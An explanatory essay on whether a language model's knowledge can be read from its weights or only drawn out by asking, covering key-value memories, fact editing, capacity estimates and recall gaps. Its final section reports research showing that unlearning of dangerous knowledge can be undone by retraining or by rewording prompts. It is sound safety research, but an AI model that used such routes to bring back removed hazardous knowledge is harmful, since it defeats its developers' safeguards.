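# Can a neural network's knowledge be read from the inside, or only by asking it?

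## What did Jim Keller claim, and what would it mean to look inside a model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it by running it on an enormous body of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word. Whatever the model can tell a user about France or chemistry comes from those numbers, not from facts the developers wrote in. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such networks contain by examining them from the inside. Almost everyone else finds out what a model knows by typing a question and reading the reply. In 2022 the chip designer Jim Keller argued that asking is the only way to find out.

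Keller made the claim in The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast's *AI* (2022), a conversation with the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the icon carver Jonathan Pageau released on 23 November, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Peterson had been wondering what would happen if someone trained a system on Shakespeare, Dante and the other canonical Western writers, extracted the gist of each, and then extracted the gist of those gists. Keller replied that when you train a model to know something, "you can't just look in it and ..." He said you have to query it, for instance by asking for the next sentence of a paragraph or the answer to a question. The quotation comes from an automatic transcript, which has "core" where Keller evidently said "query". An edited transcript, The Singju Post's *AI*, words the line differently but with the same meaning: "you can't just look at it and say, what does it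 know?"

Keller then mentioned prompt engineering, the craft of wording a model's input so that the output is useful, and compared the model with a person. He said he could not look into Peterson's brain to see what Peterson thought, so he had to ask. He told Peterson that if he killed him and scanned the state of all his synapses, Peterson would be dead and "I wouldn't know anything about your thoughts". Pageau then asked why a computer would care about anything, and the conversation turned to that question.

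Keller had said at the start that he is a computer architect and not an AI researcher. He made his name with processors at Apple and AMD, and in 2022 he was chief technical officer of Tenstorrent, which builds chips for running neural networks; Tenstorrent (2026) now lists him as chief executive. He gave some of the thinking behind the remark in an earlier interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jim Keller*, from his time at Intel. He said that information in a neural network is "distributed in some kind of fashion", and he doubted that anyone understood the mathematics of it very deeply. The remark is an engineer's aside, so it would be unfair to hold every word of it to the standard of a paper. But it is also a definite claim about how these systems work, so evidence can count for or against it.

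### From a question to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the string, and runs the model again on the longer string. Keller describes this loop later in the conversation. Prompting means giving the model a text, called the prompt, and reading its reply.

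A forward pass is one run of an input through the network, and it involves two kinds of numbers. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets. Keller gives a fair, short account of training, in which you put in an input, compare the output with the one you wanted, treat the difference as an error, divide that error across the network's layers, and correct each layer a little. After training, the weights are stored in a file and stay the same for every user and every question. The activations are the numbers the network computes during a forward pass. They change with every input and are lost afterwards unless somebody records them.

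Suppose that a user types "What is the capital of France?" into a chat program. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, lay out the steps for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 36 layers. The software first wraps the question in markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start, and cuts the result into tokens. For each token the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention step, which lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In symbols:

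$$H^0 = \mathrm{Embed}(x;\theta_{\mathrm{emb}}), \qquad H^\ell = \mathrm{Block}^\ell(H^{\ell-1};\theta^\ell), \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,36$$

Here $x$ is the string of tokens, $\theta$ is the set of weights, and $H^\ell$ is a table of activations after layer $\ell$, with one row for each token. The weights are the same for a question about France as for one about Kenya, but the activations depend on both $x$ and $\theta$. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's row to compute a score for each entry in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. If training has gone well, "Paris" gets the highest probability. The software adds it to the string and runs the model again, repeating until the most likely next token is a marker that ends the reply.

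The word "Paris" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the weights must have supplied it, though it is harder to say in what form they hold it. Researchers can watch the answer form from layer to layer. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT2-Medium, an older 24-layer model, the question about France with its answer as a worked example, then asked for the capital of Poland. After every layer, they applied the model's final scoring step as though the network ended there. For the first several layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" stood out. The top word was "Poland" at layer 18, then "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end. They found the same pattern in other models and tasks, with the switch coming about two thirds of the way through.

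Other ways of looking inside a model reveal less. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, traced the prompt "The capital of France is" through OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. They broke the model's activations into features, which are directions that correspond to some recognisable property of the input or the computation, and had a second AI model label each one. The labels run from "article usage" in the early layers to "Geographical knowledge" in the late ones. They give a plausible outline of the process, but they don't show which city is the capital of France.

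### Three things that "looking" can mean

A weight reader is a person, program or language model that tries to say what a network does from its file of weights, without ever running it. Keller's dead brain is a similar case, because a scan of its synapses would preserve the connections but none of the activity. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski draws the same parallel between synapses and weights in an interview with the Salk Institute. Keller's comparison shifts slightly, though, because he speaks of what a model *knows* and what a person *thinks*. Passing thoughts are most like activations, which a file of weights does not contain.

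Looking can also mean recording the activations during a run. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a viewer that does this for Gemma-3-4B-it, a model with 34 layers and a vector of 2,560 numbers for each token after each layer. That comes to about 87,000 numbers per token, before counting anything computed within a layer. The viewer labels each vector with the word it most resembles and lets the user change a vector and rerun the later layers. In one experiment, the prompt contained five worked examples and then the name of a country, and the model gave that country's capital, such as "Paris" for "France". The researchers then removed the part of the vector that read as one country and put in the part for another, without changing the prompt. At the layer where this worked best, the model gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs. A random change of the same size never produced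 that capital. Pasting in the entire vector from a prompt that named the new country worked 99% of the time, so the partial swap had missed some of what the model used.

People also say they are looking at a model's reasoning when they read the text it writes before its final answer. That text is output, and it may not match what the activations hold at the same moment. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma to reason step by step and checked its activations before it had written any reasoning. In the text, the answer always came at the end, but on questions that only required retrieving a fact, the correct answer was already the top word somewhere in the activations in 89–92% of cases. For most kinds of multi-step question, the figure was 39–63%, and on ordering puzzles the answer appeared in the activations only as the model wrote its last steps.

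Researchers sort their methods by the access each one needs. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, so anyone with a chat window can apply it. A method is still black-box if it uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some companies also release. A white-box method uses weights or activations, so the researcher needs the weights or the cooperation of whoever has them. This is one reason so much published work is on models such as Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and GPT-2, whose developers have put the weights online.

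Recording a model's activations is a white-box method, but it is still partly a way of asking, because there are no activations until somebody supplies an input. To study how Qwen recalls which continent a country is in, Wei and colleagues had to give the model the question "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and then the same question about China before they had anything to compare. They built their measurements from six countries and checked them on 24 further pairs. Those recordings don't directly show whether the model knows any chemistry. The researcher still has to think of the question, but looks for the answer in the activations rather than in the reply. That can matter a great deal if the reply is wrong or evasive, but it doesn't help with a question nobody thought to ask. Only reading the weights alone could avoid the need for questions entirely.

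### Three claims in one remark

Keller's few sentences contain at least three claims, and evidence could settle them differently.

The mildest version of the claim is that in practice, with the tools that exist, nobody can take the weights of a trained model and say what it knows. Whether this is true may depend on the date and the size of the network. It could have been true in November 2022 and be false now, and it could be false of a network with a few hundred weights and true of one with 7 billion. A fair test would give someone only the weights, require a specific statement about the network that they could not have guessed from knowing what such networks usually do, and then run the network to check it.

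The dead brain comparison suggests a stronger claim, that no tool would ever help. The information is in the file, since the weights and the program that runs them together fix the probability of every next token after every possible prompt. So the claim must be that the only way to get the knowledge out is to run the model on inputs and see what happens. Establishing that would take an argument about every possible procedure, because however many attempts fail, the next might succeed. Even a successful reading of one small network would leave open whether the same procedure could work on a large one.

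Keller also suggests that asking is enough. He says outright only that you *have to* ask, but he presents asking as what works where looking fails, and he names no limit to it. Evidence against this would be a case in which careful questioning doesn't bring out something a model knows, but measuring its activations or training it further does. If such cases exist and the weights are also unreadable, a model could know things that neither inspecting it nor questioning it would reveal.

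The answer depends largely on what "know" means. If knowing the capital of France just means giving the right answer to a suitable question, then asking the model is the test by definition, and reading its weights could at most predict the result. If knowing the fact instead means having an internal representation of it that the computation can use, then a model might know a fact and never state it. Interpretability researchers tend to look for the internal representation and check their findings against the model's answers. Zahedi and colleagues wanted to find what the model represented at the word "France", and they counted a swap as a success only when the model went on to name the other country's capital.

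## In what form does a trained network hold a fact?

A database stores the capital of France in a record that somebody can find, read and delete, but a trained network has no such record. A very small example shows how a block of numbers can still hold a fact that no single number in it represents.

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives another vector. A matrix can store pairs of vectors, in which the first member is the key and the second is the value. The key might be the vector that the network computes when the text has just mentioned France, and the value might be a vector that raises the score of "Paris". To store several pairs, multiply each value by its key, so that every entry of one meets every entry of the other, and add up the resulting tables:

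$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

To recover a value, multiply the matrix by its key:

$$W k_j = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies two keys entry by entry and adds up the results. If every key has length 1, the dot product is 1 when the two keys are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. If all the keys are at right angles to one another, every term except the wanted one is zero.

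Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough here. Let France have the key $k_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and Paris the value $v_1 = (1, 0)$. Let Poland have the key $k_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$ and Warsaw the value $v_2 = (0, 1)$. The keys are at right angles, since $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. The matrix is then

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{bmatrix}$$

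Multiplying it by France's key gives $(0.36 + 0.64,\; 0.48 - 0.48) = (1, 0)$, which is Paris. Poland's key gives $(0, 1)$, which is Warsaw.

Someone who had the four entries and the two keys could recover both capitals exactly with a few multiplications. Without the keys, nothing about entries such as 0.6 or −0.6 would suggest a city or a connection with France.

### More facts than dimensions

Now add Kenya, with the key $k_3 = (1, 0)$ and the value $v_3 = (1, 1)$ for Nairobi. In two dimensions no third key can be at right angles to both of the others. This one has a dot product of 0.6 with France's key and 0.8 with Poland's. The matrix becomes

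$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.8 & -0.6 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W k_1 = v_1 + 0.6\,v_3 = (1.6, 0.6)$$

France's key now gives Paris plus 60% of Nairobi, which is slightly closer to Nairobi's vector than to Paris's (a distance of 0.72 against 0.85). Poland's result is also closer to Nairobi, so a program that picked the nearest stored value would return Nairobi for all three countries. Even someone who has the keys can no longer recover the values exactly, because the three values contain six unknown numbers and the matrix has only four entries.

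In superposition, a network stores more features or facts than it has dimensions, so they overlap in the same numbers. This does much less harm in a large network than in two dimensions, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of directions almost at right angles to each other. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Gemma-3-4B-it, whose vectors have 2,560 entries, that is about 0.02. Storing a hundred other facts alongside France, under random keys, would add an error about a fifth as long as the right value. That error would point in no particular direction, so the right city should still get the highest score.

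Training effectively writes key-value pairs into a language model's matrices. When the model processes a piece of training text, a matrix receives an input vector $x_t$, and the training procedure computes an error vector $e_t$, the direction in which the matrix's output should have been different. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then adds a small multiple of $e_t x_t^\top$ to the matrix, which amounts to storing a pair with $x_t$ as the key and $e_t$ as the value. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) rewrites any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value system over its training examples. The keys are all the vectors that reached the layer during training, rather than tidy items like "France", and the finished model's file contains only the sum of these updates.

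A value can also combine many words. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues in which one matrix stores a table of which words tend to follow which. Each key is a word's vector, and its value combines the vectors for all possible next words, weighting each by the logarithm of its probability. Because the word vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, multiplying the matrix by one of them retrieves that word's row of the table with very little of the others.

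### Feed-forward layers as memories

In 2020 a group of researchers proposed that much of an actual language model works like this. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a typical transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each of these layers has two matrices. If $k_i$ is a row of the first and $v_i$ the matching row of the second, then, leaving out some constants, the layer computes

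$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The function $f$ typically turns negative numbers into zero, so a key that points away from the input contributes nothing. Each term in the sum belongs to one hidden neuron, which Geva and colleagues call a memory cell. The keys are in the file, but only as lists of numbers, so to interpret one, a researcher has to find out what kinds of text produce a vector that matches it.

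A layer's output is a sum over its hidden neurons, so reordering the neurons rearranges the weights without changing the output. The France and Poland example can serve as a layer with two hidden neurons. Its first matrix has the rows $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, and its second has the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If we swap the two rows in both matrices, all eight weights change, but the layer still gives the same output for every input. For a layer with 4,096 hidden neurons, the number of equivalent orderings has over 13,000 digits. Comparing the weights of two networks position by position is therefore a poor way to tell whether they do the same thing, and neuron 449 in one model has no special connection with neuron 449 in another.

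To find out what the cells respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia text and picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random. They ran the model over its whole training set and collected the 25 passages that matched each key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these passages. They found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. One key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows, whatever words they ended with. Only one student labelled each key, and the 25 strongest matches may not be typical of everything that activates a cell. The method also required running the model on text, not just reading its weights.

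Geva and colleagues tested the values more directly by applying the model's final scoring step to each one, which ranks possible next words and requires only the weights. They then checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that came next in the passage that best matched the cell's key. In the lower ten layers it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate rose to about 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. So the values contain information about the next word, but even in the upper layers the top-ranked word is usually wrong.

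A layer's output also combines the contributions of many cells. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 cells in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's combined output was not the top word of any single cell. A cell that promotes "Paris" might be one of hundreds that contribute to that answer, and it might contribute to many others too.

The key-value description is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that these cells are almost as easy to interpret as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into recognisable parts. The cells could be this interpretable without each fact having a cell of its own.

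### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022 Meng and colleagues used a method called Causal Tracing to look for individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They run the noisy prompt again but restore the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations must have carried information about the city. The researchers repeat this across tokens and layers to map where the information is during the forward pass. Averaged over many facts, the recovery was largest in fairly early feed-forward layers.

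Meng and colleagues then built an editing method, ROME, that changes a fact at one of those layers. The small matrix shows the principle. To make France's key bring out Warsaw instead of Paris, add $(v_2 - v_1)k_1^\top$ to the original two-pair matrix:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} -0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.4 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}$$

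France's key now gives $(0, 1)$, and Poland's still does. Changing one fact altered all four entries but left the other fact intact. ROME edits the second matrix of a feed-forward layer in this way, using statistics about many other subjects to limit side effects. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, an edit at layer 6 raised the false answer's probability, on average, by 99% of the difference between its original value and 1.

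The success of these edits doesn't seem to depend on tracing having found where the facts are. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at various layers and then tried an edit at each of those layers. If the facts were where the tracing effect was strongest, edits should have worked best there, but they didn't. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Based on tracing, many facts seemed to be at layers 1–3 or 16–20, well outside the range that editors usually choose, yet edits within that range still worked.

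The statistics may be open to objection because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same general result with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success. They also tried versions of the editing task that resembled tracing more closely. In one, which used the same noisy prompts, tracing was somewhat related to success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer was still the better strategy.

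Causal Tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, but identifying the weights that supplied it requires a further step. A successful edit shows only that changing some weights can change the answer. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a new association at one layer could presumably outweigh an old one elsewhere without removing it. Many researchers had confirmed a supposed location by editing the model there and watching its behaviour change, but Hase and colleagues warn that this doesn't show whether an edit elsewhere would have worked just as well. The question remained open in 2025, when *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* was published.

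Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a 2025 overview of the field, reports that researchers can sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by changing one part of the model, despite strong evidence that the concept is in another part. It also reports that some models contain many separate groups of components that do the same job, and that when researchers switch off one part, others sometimes take over its work. If several parts of a network can supply the same fact, the fact may have no single location.

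### How much fits

Researchers can estimate how much a network stores without knowing where it stores it. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one city out of 200 takes about 7.6 bits. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of facts in the form of triples, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and found that the models could store at most 2 bits per weight. At that rate, storing one capital out of 200 takes the capacity of about four weights, although no particular four weights hold it. The limit was the same when they rounded each weight to an 8-bit number. They estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, more than the contents of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

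Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models of the GPT family can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. For the capacity estimate they used uniformly random data, which has no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. As the training set grew, the amount memorised rose until it hit a ceiling, which was higher for larger models. When the data did contain patterns, models that were full began to generalise and memorised less about individual examples.

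The two figures measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted knowledge that a model can apply to other tasks, such as answering a question about a fact it learned in another form. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model retains about the data, even if all it can do is predict the next piece of a meaningless string. The data and the training also differed, so the gap of 1.6 bits per weight can't be taken as the amount of knowledge that no question can reach.

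Even the same approach can give very different numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), like Morris and colleagues, measured capacity on random data, in this case random labels, and got about 0.8 bits per weight. Its models were tiny, and the smallest held fewer than 5,000 bits. Like earlier studies, it found that capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and that relationship seems better supported than any particular figure.

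*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates how many weights a model has from how much it knows, which is useful when the developer keeps the number secret. It takes 2–4 bits per weight as the theoretical range for capacity. It also cites a much lower estimate by Lu and colleagues, that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, after 100 passes through the data. This is consistent with the idea that 7 billion weights could hold more than Wikipedia, because capacity is a maximum, and how close a model gets to it depends partly on how long it trains.

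### Explicit, implicit and tacit

The weights contain plenty of information, but it isn't written out anywhere. Philosophers were already arguing about cases like this in the early 1980s, when Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways a system can represent something. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) describes them. A system represents something explicitly if it contains a physical item with that meaning, such as a word or a picture, which it can interpret and use. It represents something implicitly if that thing follows logically from what it represents explicitly. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. The third kind is tacit representation, which Dennett illustrates with a pocket calculator. It gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up any rule of arithmetic, because its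 circuits work in a way that conforms to the rules.

David Kirsh's *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) and his later work instead tie explicitness to the computation a system must do to get at the information. "The fifth root of 3,125" and "5" refer to the same number, but most people have to do some work to get from the first to the second. On this view, explicitness comes in degrees and depends on who or what is extracting the information, so a system can contain information that takes a lot of computation to extract.

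Dennett's categories fit a language model awkwardly. Spitzer reserves tacit representation for know-how, like a calculator's ability to add or a swimmer's ability to turn, and says that systems represent facts explicitly or implicitly. Yet a model's weights seem to hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France in much the way that a calculator's circuits hold arithmetic, as a disposition to produce the right output from a given input. Dennett allowed that a calculator does explicitly represent the question, the answer and various results in between, and a language model's activations look similar. When GPT2-Medium worked out the capital of Poland, "Poland" and then "Warsaw" became readable in its late layers, but only during the run.

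*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses Dennett's distinction to question a common research strategy. Models can state many facts for which researchers have found no corresponding feature, and some researchers expect a larger catalogue of features to include them. That follows only if a network has a direction for everything it knows. It might instead know how a knight moves in chess through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, none of which represents the rule itself. The author accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts that they represent everything this way. If the author is right, a search for the feature that represents a fact could fail even though the model knows the fact.

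The two-pair matrix makes Kirsh's point about computation precise. Retrieving Paris with France's key takes four multiplications and two additions. The network already computes that key when it runs, so for the network the fact is close to explicit. Without the keys, we can't tell from the matrix which facts were stored in it. The same four numbers would also result from storing the value $(0.6, 0.8)$ under the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(0.8, -0.6)$ under the key $(0, 1)$, or from infinitely many other sets of pairs. The rest of the network's weights resolve this ambiguity, because they determine which vector reaches the matrix when the text mentions France. But the obvious way to find that vector is to put the word "France" through the earlier layers, which means running part of the model.

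## How much does asking bring out?

Prompting requires no theory of how the weights store knowledge, and it works the same way on a model of any size. It also tests what most people care about, which is whether the model's answers are right. A pharmacist who wants to use a model to check drug interactions can first ask it about interactions that are already well understood. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave 13 models about 21,500 questions and unfinished passages each, and collected eight answers to every one, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. This was cheap, at about $500 for a leading model by their account.

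### Listing what a model knows

Someone still has to think of the questions. In 2019 Petroni and colleagues tested language models on LAMA, a collection of factual statements, each with a word missing. A fixed list like this can show whether a model knows the facts on it, but *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) points out that it can't reveal what else the model knows.

The GPTKB project gets round this by taking each new question from earlier answers. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the first run. The researchers started with one name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about him as triples. They had the model pick out the names in its answers, asked about each in turn, and continued for up to ten steps from the starting point. After 27 hours and $3,500 they had 101 million triples about 2.9 million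 people, places and other entities. For *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), Hu, Nguyen and colleagues spent $14,000 doing the same with GPT-4.1 and collected roughly 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. The latest version, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), has only 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, but it distinguishes between different things with the same name during the crawl.

These large numbers count the model's assertions, whether or not they are true. The model supplies the answers and most of the questions, and no step in the crawl compares a triple with an outside source. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, describes the result as what models "know (or believe)". It also warns that the wording of the prompt affects the answers and that a better prompt might bring out more. The crawl also misses any subject that no earlier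 answer mentioned. The method can therefore only set a lower limit on a model's knowledge, and only after someone removes the false triples, since a model can produce a plausible but false employer for an obscure person as easily as the real one.

### Facts a model can recite but not answer questions about

A model can store a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. The clearest demonstration is in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, for which Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They chose most of these at random, so that nobody could guess one from another. They then generated a six-sentence biography for each person, with the facts always in the same order, and trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on only these biographies.

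After 540 passes through the text, the model could predict the first token of a fact more than 99% of the time when given the biography up to that point. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it how to respond to questions. It answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. Birth dates raised this average considerably. The model got 33% of them right, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name. A model more than five times the size, trained with 1,350 passes through the text, also failed.

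Accuracy after the same fine-tuning rose to 96.6% when the training text included five biographies of each person, with different wording and the sentences in different orders. Varying only the wording gave 41%, and shuffling the same six sentences five times gave 70%. Including varied biographies of some people also improved the answers about others who had only one biography. This may help to explain why models trained on the internet, which describes famous people in many different ways, do much better than the model in the first experiment.

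To find out what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. When each person had one biography, a probe predicted the employer with only around 2% accuracy from the activations at the person's name. Its accuracy stayed there until the last word before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date who went to that university works for Meta". In terms of the key-value matrix, the key was the whole preceding passage, so a question containing only the name couldn't retrieve the value. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could predict nearly everything as soon as the name appeared.

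Anyone could still get the employer's name from the model by giving it the person's own biography up to that name. But someone who already has that text has little need to ask the model.

### What current models store and fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues used the same idea to estimate how much commercial models store but fail to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the article. Two asked for the item that comes later in the text and two asked for the item that comes first, each in two wordings. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$, leaving out any that the grader couldn't mark right or wrong, the definitions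 are:

$$\text{stored: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one of 2 tasks}, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all 4 questions}$$

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they failed to recall 26–34%. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts neither stored nor known fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. But a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts the models had stored.

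The definitions alone produce some of this gap, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to count as storing a fact but all four to count as knowing it. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to store 99% of facts and know only 66%. But chance can't explain the pattern of failures. Gemini 3 Pro stored nearly as many facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages (94.5%) as from the most visited fifth (99.5%), but it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

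The direction of a question also matters. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question whose answer is A, a problem Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. For example, a model might know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to say which band played its first gig there. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When they offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models. They conclude that models learn the connection both ways but have trouble recalling it in one direction. However, a multiple-choice question lists Oasis as an option, so a model that had learned the connection only from band to club could still find the answer by checking each band.

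Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia text and more natural versions, and found that wording had no significant effect. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models answered paraphrases of the same question inconsistently. Both findings can be true, because a change of wording could stop a model from recalling some facts and help it recall as many others, leaving its overall performance unchanged. Calderon and colleagues also excluded all ambiguous questions, although real users ask them.

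Letting a model reason in writing before it answers helps it recall many of the missing facts. Models designed for such reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. Reasoning helps even with questions that have no steps to work through, such as where Oasis first played. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this. One is the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The other, which accounted for more of the benefit, is that the model recalls related facts on the way to the answer. When the researchers turned reasoning off and put those facts in the prompt, after removing any statement that gave the answer away, most of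 the benefit remained. Reasoning that contained false facts was more likely to end in a false answer.

Gekhman and colleagues also gave each model up to 100 attempts at every question. Reasoning still increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once, and in one case nearly doubled it. So even a hundred failures are weak evidence that a model doesn't have a fact. By default, reasoning models also don't recall facts as well as they can. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that some do better if the prompt tells them to think step by step, and that further training can improve their recall.

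### Further training as a way of asking

Training makes the biggest difference when somebody has tried to remove knowledge from a model. Developers want models to forget, for instance, how to make biological weapons, and researchers have invented several "unlearning" methods for this. One reverses the usual training on the unwanted facts, another disrupts the activations that dangerous prompts produce, and a third trains the model on wrong answers. Afterwards the model does badly on questions about the unwanted material, but it may still have the information and have lost only the tendency to give it.

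Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer only if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the true answer been the other year. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the information they share must be zero:

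$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tried to get the facts back. They used sets in which each fact reveals little about the others, such as the years of unrelated events. After making the model unlearn a whole set, they retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. With Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, this restored accuracy on the facts left out of retraining to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. All three unlearning methods failed in this way on all three sets of facts from the model's original training.

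The retraining is unlikely to have taught the model the missing facts. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It got at most 31.2% right, when guessing among four options would give 25%. The 88% is not the share of facts that survived, because a model with no information would still recover part of its accuracy by guessing.

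Other researchers got similar results with even less help. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely restored a model's performance by training it on unrelated data. They also found that rephrasing the question, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on the unlearned material more than tenfold. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods and reports that much of the knowledge comes back if the prompt emphasises the relevant keywords, and that methods that prevent this tend to damage the model in general. So wording can matter a great deal after a developer has trained a model not to answer, even if it matters little for ordinary facts.

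When retraining fails to bring a fact back, it's harder to say what happened. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then tried to make it forget them. For two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. The facts may be gone, perhaps because fine-tuning makes shallower changes than the original training. But Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

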